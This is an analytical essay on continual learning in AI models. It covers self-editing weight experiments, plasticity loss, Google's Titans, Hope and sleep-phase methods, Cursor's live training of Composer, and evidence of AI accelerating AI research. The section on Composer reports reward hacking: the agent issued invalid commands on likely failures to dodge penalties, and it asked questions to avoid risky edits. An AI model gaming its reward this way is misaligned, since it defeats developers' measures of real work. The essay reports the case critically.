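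In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote a small block of weights in a copy of the model with random noise, and the copy's accuracy fell from 58.5% to zero. An undamaged version of the model located the damaged layer and limited its extreme values, which brought accuracy back to 33.0%. The repair also restored most of the copy's performance on problems with images, which the model hadn't used when looking for the fault. Because the model doing the repair was undamaged, "repairing itself" overstates what it did. It also made unnecessary changes to 19 other parts of the copy. Limiting the values in the faulty part alone would have brought accuracy back to 55.0%.

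Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 couldn't improve themselves. The one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The successful edits all came from one model, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026.

### Whether gains accumulate

The experiments with measured results differ both in what the model gained and in how long they continued.

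| Experiment | Main gain | Repeated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Online Experiential Learning | Rules and tactics for a small game | Successive rounds of the same game |
| CLaaS | More reliable obedience to rules under attack | Five batches of the same kind of task |
| Editing by Astra or Claude | Recovered mathematical ability | One repair of the model |
| Self-editing | Recovered mathematical ability | Separate attempts from the same start |

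Online Experiential Learning comes closest to accumulation. Within each round, the benefit of adding lessons to the context window levelled off as the window filled. Training them into the weights made room for new ones, and the improved model then collected better records. Success rates rose again in the second round for all three model sizes that Dong and colleagues tested. By the third round of Frozen Lake, the smallest model's responses were about 30% shorter than at the start.

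Improving at one game over several rounds is different from learning a second game in addition to the first. A stronger test would be to give the model a long series of different games, like the one suggested earlier for ARC-AGI-3, and count how many attempts it needs for each new game.

A small loss in each round would matter much more over years of work than over the five batches in CLaaS. If a model lost 1% of what remained of an old skill with each new lesson, it would keep about 95% of the skill after five lessons, but only 37% after 100. Hou and colleagues describe continual pre-training of models with up to 10 billion weights, in which replaying a little old material and carefully adjusting the learning rate made the loss of performance on old data almost negligible. A system that learns by itself would have to decide what to replay, and might not have permission to keep its users'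 records.

The more edits a model tries on itself, the more likely it is that some useless ones will look helpful. *Self-WSP* (2026) describes a loop in which Qwen3.5-0.8B proposes changes to its own weights and the system checks each valid edit on two separate batches of practice problems. If an edit with no real effect had an even chance of looking better on either batch, it would pass both checks a quarter of the time, so about six would pass in a round of 24 such proposals.

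## Experiments with architectures designed to keep learning

The models in those experiments use a design in which learning normally ends before deployment. Some researchers think that a system meant to learn for years needs a different design. It has to retain old skills without losing plasticity, the ability to keep learning.

### How a network loses the ability to learn

Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of thousands of tasks and trained a network on each in turn to tell a new pair of object types apart. The network correctly labelled 89% of unseen pictures on an early task but 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a linear network, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. Guessing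 scores 50%, so the network had lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing. The later pairs were no harder on average, so the earlier training must have made the network worse at learning new tasks.

A new network has random weights, so its units respond to many different things, and training can use up this variety. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their weighted inputs add up to less than zero. If training changes a unit's weights so much that this happens for every picture, the unit stops affecting the network's answers. Small changes to its weights then make no difference either, so the calculated correction is zero and the unit keeps outputting zero.

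*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation. The method trains the network as usual but also keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes, and regularly gives a few of the least useful units new random weights. At a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per example, it would reset one unit in a layer of 1,000 every 100 examples. The method kept the network able to learn in the study's image tasks and also worked well in a preliminary reinforcement learning experiment.

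Replacing idle units doesn't necessarily prevent forgetting. The ImageNet test scored each network only on its current task, not on earlier ones. A unit that was essential for task 12 may be inactive during task 1,200, and the rule could then replace it. A system that learns on the job would need to distinguish a useless unit from one that stores a skill it hasn't needed lately.

Evidence from language models is less direct. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model. After training to follow instructions, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers think longer pre-training makes the weights more sensitive to later changes, which is related to loss of plasticity but not the same. The experiments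 described earlier, such as the five batches in *CLaaS*, are much too short to show a decline that builds up over hundreds of tasks.

### Fast and slow memory

Many of the new designs borrow from neuroscience the idea that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by learning at two speeds. Transformer explains that the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly, each in a group of neurons that overlaps little with the others. The neocortex changes gradually, much as an artificial network does in training.

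The small overlap matters because two memories interfere only where they share neurons. Any two memories would share about half their neurons if each used a random half of the total, but only about 1% if each used a random 1%. But a store with little overlap is poor at finding what its memories have in common. The slow system can do this by learning from many of them over time. Some of this learning happens during sleep, when the hippocampus replays recent experiences and the neocortex extracts general patterns from them.

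Lin and colleagues applied the idea of little overlap to language models in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (October 2025). In their model, a table of about a million small memory slots replaces one of the ordinary layers, and each token draws on only a few slots. To teach the model new facts, they updated only the slots that were used heavily for those facts and rarely for ordinary text. For example, learning about a particular French village could change a slot active mainly for that village, but would not change one that helps with French grammar in thousands of documents.

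To measure forgetting, they tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts, 71% after fine-tuning with LoRA, and 11% after sparse updates. These losses are relative, so a score of 50 would fall to 5.5, 14.5 or 44.5. The model learned about as many new facts with each method.

This is a large improvement, but the model had only 1.3 billion weights and was taught isolated facts. A few slots can hold a fact about one village, but a better way to plan a project would have to affect the model's behaviour on many subjects, so the slots storing it would probably overlap more with those used for everything else.

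### Titans and Hope

A small team at Google has spent about two years on networks that keep changing while in use. The first, Titans, adds a small neural network to a language model as a memory module and updates it as the model reads (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025, *Titans + MIRAS*). Unlike the key-value cache, the module stays the same size however much the model reads.

A module of fixed size can't keep everything, so Titans uses surprise to select what to store, according to LeMagIT's *Google cherche la clé qui ouvre la porte de l'entraînement en continu*. Titans measures surprise by how large a correction the new text would make to the module's weights. After 100 similar invoices, the next would cause only a small correction, but an invoice in an unfamiliar currency would cause a larger one. Surprise is an imperfect guide to importance, because a typing error can be very surprising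 and a routine safety instruction isn't.

In November 2025, Google Research announced a more general approach. *Nested Learning*, by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, treats a network as a set of memories that change at different rates. A transformer has only the two extremes, a context that changes with every token and trained weights that never change during deployment. Their model, Hope, fills in the range between them. It builds on Titans and adds a chain of blocks that update at different intervals, from every 16 tokens to every 16 million.

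The slower blocks add up corrections over a longer stretch of text before applying them. If a manager asks for shorter reports every day, the corrections point in the same direction and accumulate, but if she asks for a shorter report on Monday and a longer one on Tuesday, they partly cancel out. The slower blocks therefore tend to learn patterns that persist.

The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* reports tests on models with 340 million to 1.3 billion weights. The largest Hope model, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged about 58 on a set of language and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 57 for Titans and 52 for a standard transformer. These benchmarks mainly show that Hope is a competent language model. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results don't solve the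 problem of forgetting but suggest that spreading updates over several time periods reduces interference with earlier learning.

One remaining weakness is that the blocks sometimes change at the same time. If one block changes every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, both change at the 10,000th token, and a lesson could disappear from both at once. Hope also has a fixed number of weights, so new knowledge eventually has to overwrite old knowledge.

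### A sleep phase for language models

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, tried to solve both problems by periodically taking the model out of use. During the active phase it processes new material as usual, and its faster blocks change. When one of these blocks is due for an update that might overwrite something, the sleep phase begins:

1. The system calculates the update but doesn't apply it yet.
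2. It activates a small set of unused weights, called an expert, in the next slower block. It trains this expert, and nothing else, until the updated model with the expert responds much as the model did before the update.
3. It applies the update, then clears the temporary experts that the faster block gained in earlier sleep phases, which frees their space for new material.
4. The model writes practice texts, and the system trains it on a selection of them. Behrouz and colleagues call this stage dreaming.

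Suppose a text given to the model states that a company now gives its staff 25 days of holiday, up from 20, and the coming update would remove this fact from the fast block. The old version of the model, the teacher, still outputs 25, but the updated version, the student, might go back to 20. Training the new expert restores the student's answer to 25, and the fact is now stored in a slower block.

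The second step trains the student in two parts. In the first, the student writes text, and the teacher's probabilities for each token guide its corrections. Behrouz and colleagues found that the student then had the knowledge but often failed to use it, so they added imitation training, in which the student is given the start of a text the teacher wrote and has to continue it. It gets one reward for matching the meaning of the teacher's version and another for closely matching the wording. If two tokens out of ten need changing to match the teacher's version, the reward for wording is 0.8.

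The older weights stay frozen during the second step, so training can't overwrite them. The model's answers to old questions could still change, because a router chooses which experts to use for each token and might send tokens from an old question to a new expert.

Capacity is a longer-term problem. The model enters service with a finite reserve of experts, which stay switched off until needed. The slowest block has no slower one to pass its contents to. If the model activated one new expert in that block every night, a reserve of 1,000 would last less than three years.

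In the dreaming stage, the model writes its practice texts with the relevant material in its context window, as in SEAL. The router also picks an extra expert at random, to try to connect subjects that the model would normally keep apart. The system favours texts that would have a large effect on the weights and adds a few random ones for variety. It then trains a separate copy of the model on each selected text. If the copy does better on a task, the system rewards the model for writing that text.

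Dreaming doesn't remove the need for feedback, because somebody has to supply that task and a way of marking it. This is easy for a passage that comes with questions and answers, but much harder for a podcaster's taste or a firm's unwritten customs.

Turing Post describes a different proposal for a sleep phase, in which the model makes repeated passes over recent context while idle. The largest gains came on tasks that needed deeper reasoning. This is somewhat relevant to Byrnes's argument about the limited number of layers, because repeated passes give the model more sequential steps.

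### How well the sleep method worked

The paper evaluates the method on continual learning, long texts, new facts and learning from a few examples, and also tests mathematical reasoning. The tests of continual learning and long texts used only the consolidation steps, without dreaming.

In the test most relevant to continual learning, models had to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their pre-training, into English. When a model learned both languages one after the other by reading material in its context window, its performance dropped sharply. Versions of Hope with more stages of consolidation kept more of what they had learned, and the one with three stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. Ordinary fine-tuning and Cartridges, the method that compresses long texts, each did worse than in-context learning on at least one language.

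In a second test of continual learning, models based on Llama with 3 and 8 billion weights learned to sort texts into categories that were introduced in stages, such as 77 kinds of bank customer request. Hope with consolidation was more accurate than both Hope without it and elastic weight consolidation, an older method that slows changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

Two languages are a short sequence, but this is the right kind of evidence because it tests whether earlier learning survives new learning. Behrouz and colleagues also found that updating the slowest memory more often weakened retention in tests on long documents, so designers still face a tradeoff between how readily a memory adapts and how long it lasts.

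The BABILong test scatters facts through as many as 10 million tokens of text and asks questions that require combining them. Hope's score was almost perfect at that length, while Titans' score fell sharply beyond about a million tokens. *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reported that Hope had also outperformed GPT-4. That comparison is unfair to GPT-4, a model from 2023, because only Hope had been trained on this kind of task. Without such training, Hope's performance also dropped substantially.

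In the test of learning new facts, the model read passages from SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and then answered questions without seeing the passages. In one version it learned a single passage, and in the other it trained on 200 passages and answered 974 questions.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
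| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, with four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| The same, without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain disappears without dreaming, so the practice texts that the model writes, an idea taken from SEAL, seem to matter far more here than the new architecture. The model trained on all 200 passages in a single run, so the test doesn't show whether learning them one at a time would have made it forget the earlier ones.

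The test of learning from a few examples used Llama-3.2-1B and puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Sleep succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, 10% for a simpler form of test-time training and 0% for in-context learning. The researchers had removed puzzles that the model couldn't solve under standard settings. Only eight remained for the test, with five attempts at each, so the difference between Sleep and SEAL is three successes out of 40.

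In OPSD, a copy of the model that is given a worked solution guides a copy that isn't. The method improved two Qwen3 models on math problems from two American competitions, AIME and HMMT. Scores for the larger model, which has 8 billion weights, are averages over 16 attempts.

| Method | HMMT 2025 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.4% | 73.8% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.7% | 75.5% | 66.4% |
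| GRPO | 44.9% | 76.4% | 68.1% |
| OPSD | 45.1% | 76.6% | 67.4% |
| Sleep without new experts | 44.9% | 78.2% | 67.9% |
| Sleep | 46.1% | 79.2% | 69.0% |

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the 2.6-point lead over OPSD in 2024 is less than one problem. The new experts contributed about one point. They might matter more after many rounds of learning, when space is short, but these tests did not include such a sequence. The smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, also improved modestly, including from 49.8% to 53.2% on AIME 2024.

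Repeating the process many times could cause problems that a single round doesn't reveal. Behrouz and colleagues cite research in which models that learned from their own better-informed answers stopped expressing uncertainty as they reasoned, and their performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem fell by up to 40%. They also cite findings that training can collapse when repeated. They expect consolidation before dreaming to reduce these risks. The gains on two languages are encouraging, but they come from far fewer rounds than a model would need over its working life.

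### Who controls what the model learns

Google Research's post *The sleep framework* (27 October 2026) brought the method to a wider audience, and some readers thought it meant that Google had a model that makes itself smarter. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* corrects them by pointing out that the post describes a fixed architecture and training rules that people define. The paper's abstract encourages the misunderstanding by describing models that "recursively improve themselves".

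Researchers set fixed rules for when the sleep phase begins, how many experts are available, which practice texts count as promising and what earns a reward, and the model can't change them. But researchers can control these rules without checking everything the model learns, and a false statement could be consolidated as easily as a true one. According to Search Engine Journal, a mistake is easy to correct while it is still in the temporary memory. Once it is in the long-term weights, researchers don't yet know how to remove it reliably without damaging what is stored around it.

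### Sutton and Javed's big world

Sutton thinks the whole field has the problem backwards. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that "all learning is continual" and that it is strange to need a special term for it. He and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience.

Their argument starts from what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and has to be updated as its circumstances change. A delivery driver, for example, can't memorise the traffic on every road at every hour, so she needs a rough idea of the city and the ability to adjust it when a bridge closes. On this view, agents will always need to learn on the job, even with the broader pre-training that Amodei favours.

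The hypothesis gives good reason to expect new gaps to keep appearing, but it also makes it harder to argue that a continual learner could close them all. If the world is much larger than the agent, the agent can't keep everything it learns, so it has to discard some old knowledge or at least store it less precisely. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He could be right that an agent needn't lose its useful skills suddenly, but a finite network still can't retain everything.

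The two also call synthetic data "a big mistake", which conflicts with the dreaming stage of the sleep method. The SQuAD results are evidence against rejecting such data completely, since practice texts produced most of the improvement. However, those texts were based on real passages, and the big world hypothesis is a stronger objection to a model that trains mostly on data it invented.

Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about the power that a human brain uses. The image experiments behind continual backpropagation are a long way from that goal. They showed that a fairly small network can remain able to learn through thousands of tasks, but not that a trillion-parameter agent can do so while keeping its old skills, let alone on 20 watts.

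### From small models to leading ones

None of the results from these methods comes from a model as large as the leading ones. The largest models in the sleep experiments have 8 billion weights, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, or 200 times as many. Hope's original tests used 100 billion training tokens, about 1/330 of V4-Pro's total. Search Engine Journal wrote after Google's October post that nobody outside the team had replicated the sleep results, and that the post mentioned no plans to use the method in Google's products.

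Continual learning might be easier for a larger model because it has more room for separate memories. A larger model might also have more knowledge to lose, as the survey by Hou and colleagues suggested for small models. Small experiments can't settle which effect would be stronger at 1.6 trillion weights.

The computing time that the sleep method would need in practice is also uncertain. It takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of training steps. But fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as the sleep method to reach the same scores in mathematics, so the extra work may be worthwhile. Behrouz and colleagues measured this on small models, however, and a company that wanted its model to learn every night would have to repeat the process each time.

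Even a method that worked at full scale would make a product harder to manage. IBM quotes Goodhart as saying that modern AI "relies on static weights to build trust", because people expect a system that worked yesterday to work today. A model that kept learning could start to behave differently for different users, and its developer would have to retest it whenever its weights changed.

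## Deployed systems and how capability gaps have closed so far

Most companies that sell AI systems avoid having to retest their models by keeping the weights fixed and using external memory instead. According to Transformer, when Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading from a separate database of earlier chats, much as it would read an attached file.

### What products remember

The simplest kind of memory is a page of personal settings, where a user can ask once for short answers or British spelling. With memory features, the model itself saves facts from conversations. Programming agents also read an instruction file at the start of each session. Claude Code's file is called CLAUDE.md, and it might include an instruction to run a project's tests before every change. A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task, such as filling in a firm's expense form. The agent opens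 it only when that task comes up, so a large collection of skill files needn't fill the context window.

| Feature | What it stores | Who usually writes it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal settings | Standing preferences | The user | That user |
| Memory | Facts from past conversations | The model | That user |
| Instruction file | Rules for a project | The user or the model | People on the project |
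| Skill file | Steps for one kind of task | A person or the model | Anyone who has the file |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights | A training run that the customer orders | The customer |
| Live training | New weights for the model | The developer's training system | All users |

If an agent fails at a task twice, succeeds on the third attempt and saves a note of what worked, it has closed the gap itself. If an engineer instead spots the failures and writes the instruction, she has done most of the learning, and her time limits how many gaps close this way. Saved text also tends to stay with one user or team, so a thousand firms may each have to teach a product the same thing.

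Some customers can change weights too. Google's Vertex AI platform lets them adapt Gemini with LoRA, which adds thin matrices to a model. According to Transformer, an adapter takes up no more memory than a short phone video but can't handle large changes in skill. The customer has to decide what to train on and when, and the adapter stops changing once training ends.

Transformer points out that social media feeds already learn continually, adjusting in real time to what each user looks at. They get plenty of quick feedback and keep what they learn, but they have learned only to choose posts. Continual learning therefore can't supply other abilities unless the learner can also take on new kinds of task. Coding agents are a better test because they can attempt almost anything a programmer does on a computer.

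### Cursor's live training of Composer

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models, and it has trained two of them on what users do. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes the first, which predicts a programmer's next action and suggests it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject.

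The second model, Composer, is an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how Cursor extended the method to it, in an account that Daily Dose of DS, a data science site, dates to March 2026. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer, who changes her mind and leaves things unsaid. Cursor's live training uses real programmers, in a repeating cycle:

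1. Cursor puts a version of Composer into use and collects billions of tokens of interactions.
2. Its software turns users' reactions into rewards. An edit that the user keeps, for example, is a good sign, and an annoyed reply is a bad one.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to see whether anything has become significantly worse.
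5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

A cycle takes about five hours. In the earlier calculation of the time needed to close a gap, a developer took 180 days to consolidate a new skill, about 864 times as long. Short cycles also help the training itself, because the data come from the current version of the model or one very close to it. The signal is still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions.

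Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one. With the new version, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. Easier work that month couldn't explain these differences, because it would have affected both groups.

These gains are small, though. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, but if 80% of edits survived before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to 81.8%. By the earlier formula for comparing two success rates, detecting that difference takes about 7,300 edits with each version. Cursor's users could provide those very quickly, but a team of ten programmers, each requesting 20 edits a day, would need 73 working days.

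### What went wrong

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted. In one, Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those attempts never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

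In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking for clarification instead of making a risky edit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kept edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1 point, and a question earns nothing. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept is then worth −0.2 points on average, so asking is better. Cursor's reward didn't penalize asking too many questions, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if its engineers hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

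The researchers argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users complain when the work is bad. That seems right for broken commands, but a user who gets a polite question has little reason to complain. An agent that asks questions instead of making risky edits will also have more of its edits survive without being a better programmer, which is a reason for caution about the 2.28% gain.

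Small losses could also add up. An update every five hours would mean about 1,750 updates a year. If each one weakened a skill that the tests don't cover by 0.01%, about 16% of that skill would be gone after a year. Jackson and colleagues don't report measurements over such a period.

Composer comes closer than most products to closing its own gaps, judging by the two questions suggested earlier for mixed cases, because it learns from real use and the next session starts from the improved version. But Cursor's engineers decide what counts as success, and they had to fix the reward twice. The measured gains were also in work the model could already do.

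For larger improvements, Cursor relies on the ordinary method. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's improvement over Composer 2 to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. Cursor also worked on the model's communication style and how much effort it puts into a task, qualities that Cursor says benchmarks measure poorly.

### Gaps that closed while weights stayed frozen

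In most other products, the weights stay fixed until the next release. The past two years are therefore a natural experiment. If models had to learn during use to close capability gaps, few gaps should have closed, but many did.

One capability gap was in research-level mathematics. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left Tier 4 with 43 problems. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, so errors can't account for most of the rise.

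Models have also improved at long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, or at least four doublings in about 13 months.

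METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and a correction in March 2026 reduced its figures for recent models by up to 20%. The measure also requires only a 50% success rate, which an employer would rarely accept. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, so a model that can do 16 hours of such work may still struggle in a job where a new employee spends the first month learning how the office runs.

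None of these gains came from a model improving through use. Anyone who ran the original Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's tasks today should get roughly the same result as in 2025. The higher scores came from later models, which developers trained with more computing power, new data and better methods. Changes to the harness also helped, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes much of the recent pace of growth in time horizons to increased spending on reinforcement learning. Horizons had been growing about threefold a year before 2024 and were growing about tenfold a year when the essay was written. The essay predicts slower growth again in 2026 or 2027, because a developer can raise spending on reinforcement learning quickly only while it is a small part of the budget. If the total budget stays fixed, going from 1% of it to 10% multiplies this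 spending by ten, but from 50% it can at most double.

### What a history without a control group can show

The mathematics scores show that developers can close a very difficult gap with models that don't learn between releases. This one clear case is enough to refute the claim that continual learning is necessary for progress on gaps of this kind.

The history is not a test of the keystone claim, because no system with efficient continual learning was available. It also doesn't show how much sooner the mathematics gap would have closed with such a system, because there is no comparison case in which models kept learning and everything else stayed the same. Spending, methods and the use of AI in research all changed at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

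The record is also biased towards skills that benchmarks can measure, so a list of saturated benchmarks overstates how well retraining works across all the skills employers need.

A company could test the claim fairly cheaply by randomly giving half its teams an agent that keeps its notes and the other half the same agent with its notes cleared every night. After six months, it could compare the agents on both familiar and new tasks. If the agents that kept their notes did better only on familiar tasks, that would support a weak version of the claim. The strong version requires them to learn new tasks faster as well.

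### What a new release can't supply

Suppose a firm sends invoices over $5,000 to one manager, except those from a supplier she once had a dispute with, and nobody has written the exception down. A new model is no more likely to guess the exception than the old one, even if it is much better at mathematics, because the information isn't in any text its developer could have trained it on.

A better model may still help indirectly, by asking sensible questions or making better use of notes. In the banking tests described earlier, saved corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by more percentage points than they raised that of Mistral Large, a weaker model. So new releases can make private knowledge easier to acquire, although someone inside the firm still has to supply it.

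Live training of a single shared model doesn't solve this problem either. If programmers at one company reject every edit that indents code with tabs, and those at another reject every edit that uses spaces, their corrections push the same weights in opposite directions. A line in each company's instruction file would resolve the conflict. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, where the feedback would be consistent, but a small organisation would provide much less of it.

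Some gaps remain open even on public tests. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released the GDPx benchmark, which tests agents on work in economically valuable fields. The best model scored 12%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, but developers have had little time to train for it. If scores rise as quickly as they did on FrontierMath, developers will have closed another gap. If scores rise but the same models still disappoint at work, that will be better evidence that something other than training is missing.

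### AI research as the more basic ability

Patel rejected the rival view that automated researchers will invent continual learning, which would make AI research the capability that could supply all others. He thought systems without a child's ability to learn were unlikely to invent continual learning.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work.

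For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data and interviewed staff over 11 weeks. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimated share was about 80%, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

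If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

That is far less than employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported. They said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. They may be overestimating, but the two figures could also be consistent. If AI did 41% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only about 1.6 times as fast.

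Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. The trend also depends on models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

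Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it's hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his summary of METR's findings, which include the conclusion that AI can't yet make, on its own, the most important contributions to training a model. Google makes a similar claim about speed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, credits the recent leap in its models to AI that helps build its successors, Business Standard reports.

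### Anthropic's changing estimate

Anthropic's judgement changed within a few months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in one year. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

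In August, Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version of that report. In September, Anthropic had still not found a sustained doubling, although Mowshowitz says that Anthropic estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic then prepared to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a document warning investors of risks. Zinner compared three versions of this document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Playtech's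 *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays an article in Gizmodo, also says that Anthropic now treats the threshold as reached.

A day before the last version, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But the determination rests on forecasts that Anthropic hasn't published, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to tell investors that its research is accelerating. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

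The evidence weakens Patel's objection without refuting it. Systems that can't learn as a child does are already speeding up AI research, but nobody has shown that they can solve this learning problem. METR measured an acceleration in the benchmark scores of successive models, which means developers are closing gaps faster by the method they already used. If the pace doubles, a gap that developers can measure and train for stays open half as long, but that doesn't help a model learn something they can't train for, such as the unwritten rule about invoices.

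Even if automated researchers invented an efficient continual learner, it would still need data and feedback from each workplace. Research ability could therefore come first without replacing the continual learning that the keystone claim requires. The two abilities could also strengthen each other, since an agent that learned from every experiment it ran would become a better researcher.

### How the forecasts have fared

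Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With a month of the year left, the forecast looks wrong by a demanding standard. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and learn new information without overwriting old memories. No product described here does all of that. Composer comes closest to collecting its own training data, but people designed its rewards.

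Douglas has a better case on a looser standard. Agents keep notes between sessions, strong models can work out an unfamiliar game as they play, and one company updates a model's weights several times a day. But the word "satisfying" is vague enough that two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether he was right.

In June 2025, according to Transformer's summary, Patel forecast that the problem wouldn't be solved within the next few years. That has held so far, but less than a year and a half has passed, so this is still weak evidence for his forecast. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution. He gave no date, and nobody has agreed which papers count.

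The prediction that METR's time horizons would soon grow more slowly is also hard to check, because METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the strongest models. METR's findings at Anthropic, which come from a different measure, suggest that progress there had not slowed by October 2026. Two other forecasts remain open. Mowshowitz says that, by a naive extrapolation, AI will be able to fully automate its own improvement in less than a year. OpenAI aims by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

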